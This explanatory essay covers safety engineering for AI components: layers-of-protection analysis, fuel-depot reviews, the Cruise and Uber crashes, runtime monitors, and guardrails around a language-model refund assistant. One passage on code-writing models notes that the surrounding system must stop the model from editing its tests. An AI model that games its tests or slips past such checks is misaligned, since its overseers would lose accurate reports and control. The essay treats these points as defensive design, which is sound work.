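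Applied strictly, these conditions seem to disallow one of the credits in Chambers's own tank example. The second operator, on finding the level too high, stops the filling by setting off the automatic trip. The operator's check and the trip therefore share equipment, yet the example credits each with a factor of 10. In his 2016 talk, Chambers said that HSE would not accept a claim for an operator who relies on another layer's shut-off equipment. Without the operator's credit, the site would need a safeguard with a PFD of about 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The example was meant to compare two ways of adding up causes, and that comparison still holds. But an ordinary project team can easily credit shared equipment twice if a specialist can do so in an illustration.

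Many useful measures receive no credit as safeguards. Floor markings and staff training in the warehouse are examples, partly because nobody can say how often they take effect and partly because they already affect the other figures. If trained staff get clear of the robot nine times out of ten, that figure already includes the effect of training, and a separate factor for training would count it twice. A higher confidence threshold or a better camera changes how often the AI component misses people, so its effect is counted in the frequency of the initiating event.

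There are also limits on the reliability anyone may claim for equipment that is not built as a safety system. According to HSE, the lowest failure rate anyone may claim for an ordinary control system is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 11 years. As a protection layer, such a system can reduce the frequency by a factor of 10 at most. These limits come from the process industry and do not bind a warehouse, but they guard against meeting a risk target merely by claiming a lower failure rate. A model that missed 1 person in 10,000 would make the robot's initiating event happen once in ten years, just inside the limit. A claim of 1 in 100,000 would be outside it, however good the test results.

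### What the Buncefield reviews found

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. A joint group of regulators and industry then proposed layers of protection analysis (LOPA) as the common method for deciding how reliable overfill protection had to be, and depot operators sent their analyses to the Health and Safety Executive. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, tabulated data from 15 of these analyses and examined seven in detail.

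The most common problem, found in all 15 analyses, was the use of figures from tables in the industry standard without sufficient justification. The analysts never explained how they had identified the initiating events. Many analyses did not show that their layers were independent, and often the same level gauge or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. Only one analysis included a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far the result moves when an assumption changes, and it varied a single figure.

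The starting figures in two of the analyses were far apart. At one site, the analysts estimated how often a ship might bring too much ethanol, based on 14 deliveries a year. They assumed a probability of 0.001 that the ship carried more than its papers stated, 0.001 that an outside checker failed to notice, and 0.1 that the tank operator failed to notice during filling. On these figures, all three would happen together about once in 700,000 years. At a site with 192 deliveries a year, the analysts used a method for estimating human error and expected staff to miscalculate the free space in a tank about nine times a year, which the reviewers considered reasonable.

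The yearly totals for all initiating events at these two sites differ by a factor of about 50,000, although the second site has only 14 times as many deliveries. Part of the gap comes from how the sites counted, since the first had already included checks that the second treated as protection layers. But the reviewers suspected the first site had counted its tank operator twice, once in the cause and again as a layer. They also thought the first site's frequencies were too low because it had split a cause into several steps and multiplied them as if they were independent.

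Double counting also affected the modifiers. Several analyses counted the small number of staff on site twice, first as a reason nobody would be near the explosion and then as a reason nobody would die. Another site multiplied its risk estimate by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. Together these factors cut the estimate tenfold, although none of the measures should have received any credit.

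The recommendations were often better than the calculations behind them. Eleven of the 15 analyses recommended a new or replacement system with a safety integrity level, which Chambers and colleagues thought was a good position given the problems they had found. An analysis with poor figures can still identify the weak point. Poor figures are more dangerous when they lead people to conclude that nothing more is needed, as may have happened at the ethanol site, where the analysis found no shortfall.

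HSE helped to write detailed guidance, which was published in December 2009, and the regulator then asked for analyses from the 50 British sites with tanks of the relevant kind. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, found that these analyses had more supporting evidence than earlier ones but still contained many of the same errors. In one analysis, two operators checked the same tank level. The analysts gave each operator an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million, although people who work together tend to make the same mistakes. Some analyses took the probability of ignition from data on blowouts at offshore platforms. One engineer could not say where his company's error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them.

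Neither review can show how often LOPA goes wrong in general. The first covered 15 analyses from one industry, and the reviewers accepted the companies' descriptions of their sites without checking them. The second gives examples without counting them. Still, fuel storage is an old business with fairly simple equipment, and people assessing AI systems seem unlikely to do better with less experience to draw on.

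Chambers and Pearson describe analysts who took the basic error probability for a type of task and didn't adjust it for stress, tiredness or poor conditions. An analyst of an AI system makes much the same mistake by taking a model's miss rate from a standard test set and ignoring the dim aisles of the hall where the model is used.

The robot's result is just as sensitive to its inputs. Suppose the model misses 1 person in 300, the scanner's PFD is 0.03, and people fail to get clear 3 times in 10. Each figure is about three times worse than in the original calculation, and none would look absurd in a report. Together they give 0.03 collisions a year, or about one every 33 years instead of one every 1,000. The missing factor rises from 10 to 300.

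### Where severity comes in

LOPA fixes the outcome at the start and calculates its frequency. This suits an explosion, but a robot can cause anything from a bruise to a death. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, uses a related formula that includes severity:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity, given failure and harm

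All three terms apply to a particular system with its safeguards, and the result is a loss per use. For the robot, a use is one encounter. The probability of failure is 0.001, the model's miss rate. The probability of harm given failure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the chance that the scanner also fails and the person does not get clear. If an average collision causes the loss of 40 working days, another invented figure, the expected loss is 0.00004 days per encounter, or 0.04 days a year.

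Better training data lowers the probability of failure, the scanner lowers the probability of harm given failure, and a lower speed mainly lowers the severity. LOPA would reflect the lower severity only if the analyst assessed bruises and broken bones as separate outcomes, each with its own target.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whenever its terms are defined. The estimates that go into it may still be wrong, and Srivastava says that the method as a whole has not been empirically validated. The formula comes from earlier work by Srivastava and Sah, which assumed that harm requires a failure. *R-BED* treats harm without failure separately.

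Severity has to be measurable, for example in days of lost work. Srivastava advises against turning a violated right into a number to average it. An average can also hide a rare disaster. One death in 1,000 years and a bruise every week might have the same expected loss, but few people would find them equally acceptable.

### Applying layers of protection to AI

In the conference presentation *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) adapted LOPA and three other traditional methods to AI. His example, which is similar to the warehouse robot, is a small driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. It steers using cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and an opaque AI system makes every decision about steering and speed. Chambers allows AI-based safeguards as protection layers and notes how independent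 each layer is.

One row of his worksheet covers a navigation error caused by gradual changes in the surroundings since training. He assumes that the error would cause a collision once in ten years if nothing prevented it, and sets a target of one collision in 100,000 years.

| Layer | PFD | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle detects an anomaly and goes into a safe state | 0.1 | May fail with the main AI if both learned from similar data |
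| An operator overrides the vehicle remotely | 0.1 | Depends on tiredness and reaction time |
| A second, lidar-based system avoids the collision | 0.01 | A different sensor and algorithm reduce shared failures |
| An operator presses a hard-wired stop button | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

Chambers multiplies all four without adjusting for the doubts in the right-hand column and gets one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. Under the strict rules, the anomaly detector would get no credit until someone had shown that it doesn't share the main system's blind spots. If the same operator has to use the remote override and press the button, those two layers count as one. That leaves 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one collision in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target. The true rate may lie between these two figures, since layers that share some failures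 can still add some protection, but a correct estimate would have to account for that dependence.

The lidar layer's sensor is less different than the note suggests, because the vehicle's main system already uses lidar. In another row, about a person entering the vehicle's path, Chambers credits this layer and a conventional safety laser scanner with a PFD of 0.01 each. Both measure distance with laser light, and a dusty hall could affect both. A PFD of 0.01 is also a strong claim for the lidar layer, which Chambers calls a "Diverse AI System". Chambers gives no test results to show that this layer fails on only one demand in a hundred.

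He presents the worksheet as conceptual, so it would be unfair to read its numbers as measurements. He acknowledges that the assessment leaves out hardware faults, and he concludes that analysts cannot assume independence because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. He calls the approach an initial step and expects it to help with "simple AI based systems". In 2016 he described LOPA as poorly suited to complex systems because their many dependent failures violate its central assumption. He also warns that periodic reassessment may miss risks that change while an AI system is in use. But his claim that the case study provides "practical evidence" for the method goes too far. The case study shows that engineers can fill in the forms for an AI-controlled vehicle, but there are no accident or test data to compare the result with.

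LOPA is easier to justify when the AI is only a source of initiating events and conventional equipment provides the protection layers. The analyst must still estimate how often the model fails where it is deployed, which is difficult, but doesn't have to show that two trained models fail independently. This would be a reason to improve the robot's laser scanner next, rather than a second camera model.

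The same approach can work for software. Srivastava gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds, with a check on the company's server that rejects any refund above a limit. An assessor could give this check credit for reducing the risk of a single huge refund, because nothing the model writes can change it. It would get none for the risk of a thousand small refunds to the wrong customers, since each is under the limit.

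## Which measures around an AI component catch its errors, and what happens next?

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers every step from detecting a problem to starting a response in time and carrying it out. Suppose the warehouse robot's scanner detects 995 out of 1,000 people in its path. When it detects someone, the signal reaches the brake in time in 998 out of 1,000 cases, and when the signal arrives in time, the brake stops the robot in 997 out of 1,000 cases. All three steps succeed in 0.995 × 0.998 × 0.997 = 0.99 of demands, so the PFD is 0.01. A perfect scanner would only halve that figure, because the signal and the brake cause the other half of the failures.

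The functional safety part of the Fraunhofer catalogue describes how to design and test such chains around a trained model. Poretschkin and colleagues adapted several requirements from a safety standard for industrial robots. They first published the catalogue in 2021, before large language models became common in products, but the procedure doesn't depend on the kind of model.

### Building the chain

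Developers begin by deciding which errors the embedding has to catch. An error can start with the input, such as a camera image too dark for the model, or with the AI component's output, such as too many detections at once. Under the catalogue, developers should also consider foreseeable misuse and an unexpected start, and explain why they leave any kind of error unchecked.

Developers then set targets for each check, specifying how often it may fail, how quickly it must react, and at what point a gradually worsening input counts as bad. If nobody can list the bad inputs in advance, developers also discuss whether the check has to work on kinds of input they did not consider when designing it.

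The time a safeguard has to respond depends on its range and on the robot's speed and stopping distance. The 500-kilogram robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and needs 0.56 metres to stop. The scanner reacts to anything closer than 0.8 metres, which leaves 0.24 metres, or 0.16 seconds of travel, so the scanner and the relay together must take less than that. The camera covers ten metres, so a check on its images has about six seconds if the person ahead is standing still. Waiting for three suspicious images in a row, at ten images a second, adds 0.2 seconds, which is acceptable for the camera check but too long for the scanner.

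Next, the developers draw up a table in which every kind of error has at least one response. For the robot, part of it might look like this:

| Error | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The camera delivers a black image | A count of defective pixels | Continue at walking pace with the scanner alone |
| The model loses a person it has just reported | Comparison with earlier images | Keep the last position for a moment and slow down |
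| The camera misses a glass door | A pressure sensor in the bumper | Stop on contact |
| The scanner's window is dirty | A self-test | Stop and call a technician |

The catalogue's example of a glass door shows why detection and response need checking together. The pressure sensor reacts only when the robot touches the pane. The pallet robot, if moving at full speed, would then travel another 0.56 metres, through the door. If the bumper compresses by 5 centimetres, the robot can stop within that distance only if it is moving at about 0.45 metres per second or less. The sensor is a poor safeguard for this robot unless the robot also slows down near glass. The laser scanner may not help, because much of its light passes through a clear pane.

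A check can also fail silently, and then the later steps that depend on it never start. Designers usually deal with this by treating a missing signal as an alarm. The scanner sends a signal many times a second while the way is clear, and the drive loses power when the signal stops, whether because a person is in the path or because a cable has been cut.

The last step before use is to trigger the chain of detection and response on purpose. Poretschkin and colleagues require tests of the individual checks and responses, and then a test of the finished application under real conditions. In the warehouse, testers could tape over the lens, unplug the scanner, delay the model's reports by half a second and place a crouching dummy at a low shelf. Each time, they would have to see both the detection and the right response. They would also keep some faults in place long enough to see whether the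 robot ends its emergency operation and stops. Such tests can find cases where detection doesn't lead to the right response, which an accuracy score never shows, but they cover only the triggers somebody has thought of.

### Checks on the input, the model and the output

Ordinary software can detect many input faults, such as a missing image, a wrong file format or too many defective pixels, without analysing what the image shows. It is harder for it to detect an input that has no technical fault but lies outside the model's intended domain. In one of the catalogue's examples, somebody speaks to a voice assistant in a language it was not built for, and the assistant interprets the sounds as an order for a product. Unexpected inputs can occur even in a closed setting. For example, a person may end up on a conveyor belt that should carry only parts.

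For such cases, developers can train a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs. The catalogue proposes a test of whether the detector works on unexpected inputs. Developers remove one kind of image from the data, for example everything recorded in dim aisles, and retrain the model on the rest. They then count how many of the removed images the detector flags, and repeat the process with other kinds of image. The test is sensible but requires a lot of retraining, and its result depends on how closely the removed images resemble the unexpected inputs that occur in use.

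An uncertainty estimate is the AI component's own figure for how likely an output is to be right. Other software can respond to a low figure by slowing the robot. One method, the deep ensemble, uses several separately trained models and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that neural networks often give high confidence to blatant mistakes. Developers can correct the figures afterwards, which is called calibration. In a well-calibrated model, 90 per cent of the outputs given 90 per cent confidence are right.

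A model can be well calibrated overall and still have a dangerous weakness. Suppose the robot's model labels 1,000 objects as "person" or "not a person", each with 90 per cent confidence. It correctly labels 855 of the 900 objects in plain view, but only 45 of the 100 that are partly behind shelves. Its calibration error is zero because 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct, even though its labels for objects behind shelves are slightly worse than a coin toss.

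Another measure, the Brier score, shows the difference if developers calculate it separately for each group. In its simplest form, it is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90 per cent confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong answer at the same confidence scores 0.81. The average is then 0.05 for objects in plain view and 0.45 for those behind shelves. The catalogue allows for such separate evaluation and gives the example of a person detector that is overconfident about people in bright clothes, but developers have to think of the groups themselves.

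Output checks can compare the AI component's result with a fixed limit. If the component estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 kilometres an hour, for example, the check can reject the speed as implausible and have a second unit verify it. Software can also compare an output with those from the previous images, or with the readings of separate distance and speed sensors. A limit on actions, such as a top speed near the shelves, restricts what the robot does, whatever the model reports.

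Most of these checks would probably miss the model's failure to detect the crouching worker. The image shows a familiar hall in normal light, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to flag it. The model reports no person, so there may be no detection for software to mark as low-confidence. It also reports no person in the next image, so its outputs are consistent. Only the scanner, which doesn't use the camera, can reveal the mistake, and the speed limit reduces the injury if the scanner fails too. The other checks are useful for different errors, such as those caused by glare or detections that appear and disappear between images. An assessor therefore has to determine which errors each check can catch, and the catalogue calls for evidence that complementary measures are only weakly correlated.

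### What false alarms cost

A monitor that checks often will raise many false alarms, even at a low error rate. Suppose software examines ten camera images a second for signs that the model has lost track of a person, and raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000. In an eight-hour shift it examines 288,000 images and stops the robot unnecessarily about 29 times. If each stop takes two minutes, the warehouse loses almost an hour of the robot's work, or 12 per cent of the shift.

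In the earlier calculation, the model missed about one person a year in the robot's path. Over 250 working days, the monitor would produce roughly 7,200 false alarms for that one miss. Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and somebody might switch the monitor off. To limit false stops to one in a five-day week, the monitor could be wrong on no more than one image in 1.4 million.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more genuine errors. They can also require several suspicious images in a row. This helps much less than it would if false alarms occurred at random, because a reflection on a wet floor stays in view for seconds. A milder response to each alarm is often better. If an alarm only slows the robot for a few seconds, the warehouse can tolerate many more alarms than if each one needs a technician. The reduced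 speed must be low enough for the scanner and the brake to deal with whatever the model has missed.

The catalogue describes the same trade-off on a production line, where a model sends doubtful products to experts for inspection. The estimates have to be good enough to find defects without rejecting too many sound products or making the experts inspect nearly everything. Lost availability mainly costs money in the warehouse, but it can be a safety problem when people depend on the system, as with an alarm that calls an ambulance.

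### Carrying on or stopping

Once an error is detected, the application can keep basic functions running or enter a fail-safe state. Poretschkin and colleagues recommend the first option, fault tolerance, for isolated or brief failures with manageable risk. A single error must not lead to a loss of safety. Where reasonably feasible, the application also reports each error to the user. If nobody can correct the error and safe operation is no longer possible, the application must enter the fail-safe state.

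In one example, a car's object detector becomes so uncertain that its estimate of an object's position is no longer reliable. The car may briefly ignore the new detections if it was last known to be far enough from the object for its speed. Otherwise it should brake at once.

The same reasoning gives the robot a time limit. Suppose the camera fails when a worker is five metres away and walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot takes 0.75 seconds to stop. In that time it travels 0.56 metres and the worker 1.2 metres, so braking must begin when they are still 1.76 metres apart. They close the remaining 3.24 metres at a combined 3.1 metres per second, which takes just over a second. The robot can therefore keep moving through about ten missing reports, provided nobody else steps into the aisle. Someone who was out of view when the camera failed could do so, which is a good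 reason to slow down immediately.

Under the catalogue, developers should specify when the application enters a fail-safe state, how quickly and reliably it does so, and how much damage they accept during the transition. Switching off is enough for a robot vacuum cleaner. A moving driverless vehicle may need to slow down gradually and warn others, and a drone whose motors stop will fall. Even the warehouse robot may block an escape route when it stops. Some designs hand control to a person instead, which helps only if that person is ready to take over.

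If an application can injure people or cause very high financial damage, the catalogue also requires a stop function for human intervention. It must take priority over all other functions and remain active until somebody explicitly confirms a reset. Without the reset requirement, software could cancel a stop as soon as it calculated that the stop was no longer needed.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

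On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then drove towards the side of the road with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in both reports. The times below count from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian.

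| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian fit a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead, and immediate braking would still avoid contact |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software registers a side impact |
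| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connect, with the manoeuvre already under way |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode for impaired driving |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the parts apparently worked as built. Koopman speaks of functional insufficiencies, meaning that the design was inadequate for the situation.

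Two simple checks helped. The taxi was tracking the pedestrian only intermittently by the time it braked, but the software detected something in the road and treated it as a possible person. Later, the wheel-slip check ended the manoeuvre without any information about why the wheel was spinning. Without this check, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Both checks worked without a correct picture of the scene, much like the warehouse robot's scanner, but acted too late to prevent the injury.

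When a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, its software detected the collision but responded wrongly because it misjudged what had happened. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent named three errors that led the taxi to drive on instead of making an emergency stop. The software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location.

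The taxi was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Pulling over may well be right after a scrape with another car, since a vehicle standing in traffic can cause a second accident, but it is a terrible choice when a person is under the taxi.

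When the software cannot tell these cases apart, the designer has to compare the consequences of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car, D the extra harm from driving on in that case, and B the harm from briefly blocking the lane. Staying put is better if p × D is greater than B. If D is a thousand times B, staying put is better whenever p exceeds one in a thousand. The taxi had just hit something its software presumed to be a person, so p was surely far higher.

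Koopman concludes that the car should at least have waited briefly for its remote operators, and should not have moved until it was clear where everyone nearby was. He suspects that public criticism of stranded Cruise taxis had encouraged the company to clear lanes quickly. This is plausible, but he offers no design documents to support it. A stop that lasts until somebody confirms a reset would have prevented the dragging. The Fraunhofer catalogue requires such a stop for human intervention, but not for automatic stops.

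A limit on the taxi's actions might have helped earlier. The taxi sped up by about 13 km/h in the 2.6 seconds that the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California's traffic rules call for due care and lower speed near a pedestrian on a crossing. A fixed rule against accelerating towards a person would have needed no prediction, and would probably have left the taxi slower and further back when the Nissan hit her.

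Cruise's response also failed. Its remote contractors had seen and heard the collision, but Cruise at first classified it as minor. An employee told investigators that staff had abandoned the emergency playbook because it was "too manually intensive". By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the report Cruise filed. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging to regulators but relied on a video to show it, and in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The investigators found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators.

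Cruise also kept the rest of its fleet running, and its chief executive called the event an extremely rare edge case. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in early November. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, operators should log accidents and check whether the application responded as intended. This is urgent in a fleet because if one car responds wrongly, all the others may do the same. Koopman notes that Exponent's report is heavily redacted and advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

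### A simple monitor that can overrule the AI

If nobody can verify a learned controller, engineers can place a small program, called a monitor, between it and the machine. The controller proposes each command, and the monitor checks whether the machine could still reach a safe state after carrying it out. If it couldn't, a simple backup controller takes over. Engineers then verify the monitor and the backup, and assume little or nothing about the AI component.

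For the warehouse robot, the monitor could apply one inequality to the scanner's distance reading:

free distance ≥ v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brake acts, and a the deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.15 + 0.56 = 0.71 metres to stop. If a command would leave less than that distance to the obstacle, the backup brakes. The backup program is short enough for engineers to prove that the robot always stops before it reaches the obstacle, even if the learned controller commands full speed.

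The proof assumes that the scanner reads correctly, the brake delivers its full force and the obstacle stands still. The second assumption would fail with the 1,000-kilogram load, which halves the deceleration. The monitor would then need the load's weight as an input or have to use the heaviest possible weight. The third fails if a worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. He covers 1.36 metres before the robot stops, which raises the required distance to about 2.1 metres. A monitor that treats every obstacle as an approaching person is safer, but in a narrow aisle it would stop the robot for every shelf within two metres.

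In December 2024, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York described guardrails as a growing trend in discussions of risk in AI models. The argument for certifying the guardrail instead of the AI is that the guardrail is small and clearly specified, and its proof stays valid when developers retrain the model. For example, if a verified monitor stops a robot in front of anything solid, developers do not have to show that the model recognises every crouching worker.

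*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), written for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, includes a model argument for this design, in which a safety monitor is part of a system with at least one learned part. Khlaaf, who criticised the use of hardware methods for AI, is a co-author. The paper also provides templates for "defeaters", which are reasons why an argument might not hold, as the heavy load would be for the robot.

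A guardrail works best when a simple sensor can recognise the dangerous state and a simple action can end it. In the warehouse, being too close to an obstacle meets both conditions. Neither condition held at Cruise when a person was under the car, because the sensors had a poor view of the area and the software's fail-safe manoeuvre made things worse. If recognising the danger takes a second trained model, the guardrail needs much the same evidence as the model it guards.

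The AI's quality still matters when a guardrail is in place. The worse the model, the more often the monitor has to act, and each demand is another chance for the scanner or the brake to fail. A model that missed one person in 100 instead of one in 1,000 would raise the demands from one a year to ten and, at the same PFD, raise the risk tenfold. So the guardrail's certificate has to state how many demands it assumes, and the operator has to count how many occur.

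### Limits for applications built on language models

A foundation model is a large general model that companies adapt to many tasks, and most language-model products are built on one. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) extends the Fraunhofer approach to such products. According to the paper, it is practically impossible to describe all the inputs that the model itself may receive, so the assessment covers the application, where the task is known. This makes the embedding even more important, because developers can specify what a refund assistant may do much more easily than what its model may write.

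Suppose a shop lets a language model answer customers and issue refunds. Four kinds of measure could surround it:

| Measure | In the refund assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limit | The assistant's account can read only the current customer's orders | Mistakes about those orders |
| Server-side check | The payment server rejects refunds over €50 and stops at €2,000 a day | Wrong refunds within the limits |
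| Output filter | Software blocks replies that contain another person's address | Wording that the filter does not recognise |
| Reversible action | Refunds wait 24 hours before the money leaves | Mistakes that nobody notices in time |

Like the robot's monitor, the permission limit and the server-side check run outside the model, and no reply the model writes can change them as long as its account cannot alter their settings. The daily total also limits the loss from many small mistakes that a limit on each payment lets through. If staff take three days to notice a problem, the shop loses at most €6,000, whatever the model's error rate. The daily total, too, reduces availability. After a faulty batch of products, honest claims might come to €5,000 in a day, and many customers would have to wait.

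An output filter is usually weaker. A search for a fixed pattern, such as a card number, is easy to test, but a filter for bad advice generally needs another language model. That second model may make similar errors to the one it checks, and it can produce false alarms, like the robot's image monitor. In a service that sends 10,000 replies a day, a filter that wrongly blocks one reply in 100 stops 100 replies a day.

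Reversible actions give the other checks more time. Holding a refund for 24 hours allows a slower, more thorough review, just as ten metres of camera range allows more images. For a database, the equivalent is a transaction, a group of changes that the software either completes or undoes as a whole. Without one, stopping an assistant halfway through moving customer records could leave some records in both places and others in neither. Fault tolerance is often easier for an assistant than for a robot. If the payment server goes down, the assistant can keep answering questions and queue refunds.

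Mock and colleagues describe a familiar check for a model that writes program code. A development team would still run the same tests it runs on code written by people, and the results would justify confidence in the program. The system around the model needs to prevent it from editing the tests, and the team should be able to restore the previous version. There are more opportunities for such measures when the output passes through other software before it takes effect. A chatbot that gives medical advice offers fewer, since the text itself can cause harm and the service cannot undo what a patient does after reading it.

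## Can a human supervisor count as a safeguard?

A human supervisor counts as a safeguard only if that person can notice that the AI component has failed, understand what is wrong, decide what to do, and do it before anyone gets hurt. These steps match the "detect – think – do" test for a complete protection layer. Chambers told engineers in 2016 that companies that count an operator as a safeguard often consider only whether the operator would detect the hazard. The supervisor also needs the authority to act without asking anyone first.

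Even detecting a fault can be harder with AI than with an ordinary machine. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose an AI system's faults as they emerge. Suppose the warehouse puts a supervisor in a control room with a stop button and a screen that marks every person the model has detected. When the model misses the crouching worker, the screen looks the same as it does when the aisle is empty. To notice the error, the supervisor needs a separate view, such as the raw camera picture, and must be watching it at the right moment.

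Supervisors also differ in how close they are to each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves every decision, from one on the loop, who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and from one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall results. The first two can interrupt a particular accident. The third sees the results too late to do so, but the review may lead to changes that prevent later accidents.

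### How often operators fail

HSE typically assumes a probability of failure on demand of 0.1 for an operator in a well-designed system. It considers 0.01 the best achievable figure, and only if the company takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows companies to claim that an alarm with a human response, treated as a "low integrity" function, reduces risk by a factor of up to 10. To claim more, they must treat the whole function, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, under the same standard as an automatic shutdown.

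The operator is only one part of the protection layer. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that followed the Buncefield explosion, also includes the alarm, the screen or panel, any communication between staff, and the equipment that finally stops the process. If the alarm fails on 5 per cent of demands, the operator on 10 per cent and the stop signal on 1 per cent, the layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.15. The guidance gives no credit for occasional, ad hoc checks. Operators need time formally set aside for checking, a written procedure, and practical tests of whether they can still do the job.

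Most AI applications will struggle to give a human supervisor enough time to respond. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) accept a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes, explicit criteria and instructions, no need to coordinate with others, and feedback on whether the action worked. If any of these is missing, the company has to calculate the figure or collect its own data, for example from timed drills. They also want more than five minutes for a response from a control room and more than ten for one in the plant. Bridges, Dowell and Massello are consultants describing what they consider good practice, and they offer no trial showing that operators working under the four conditions fail only one time in ten.

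The camera's range gives the warehouse supervisor only about six seconds, far less than five minutes. The refund assistant is better suited to human supervision, because the shop holds each refund for 24 hours. But if a clerk has one hour a day to check 100 refunds, each refund gets 36 seconds, which may be too little time to read the customer's complaint and look up the order.

### The operator who also runs the process

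An operator whose own mistake caused a problem does not count as a safeguard against it. Bridges and colleagues explain that whatever caused the mistake, such as tiredness, distraction or faulty instructions, may still be present when the operator has to respond. In the fuel depots that Chambers reviewed, the same person might calculate the free space in a tank, select the tank, watch it fill, check the level and answer the alarms. An operator who has overestimated the free space may well judge a rising level against the same wrong figure.

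According to Chambers, HSE also refuses credit when the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or has other demands on his time. A warehouse manager who sets the robots' load limits, handles deliveries and watches the screens would be refused credit for several reasons. The fuel storage guidance allows companies to argue for "sufficient" rather than absolute independence, but only with a detailed study of how each person and piece of equipment could fail.

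### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the data behind this timeline come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

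| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Still looking down |
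| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back braking for one second without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Impact at about 63 km/h | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

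The Volvo came with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. In a separate track test, however, a standard car also avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

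Uber's own system could brake hard, but Uber had restricted it. The system waited one second before braking hard, to avoid doing so for false alarms. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact. The operator was therefore the main safeguard in an emergency, and she had to recognise the emergency herself.

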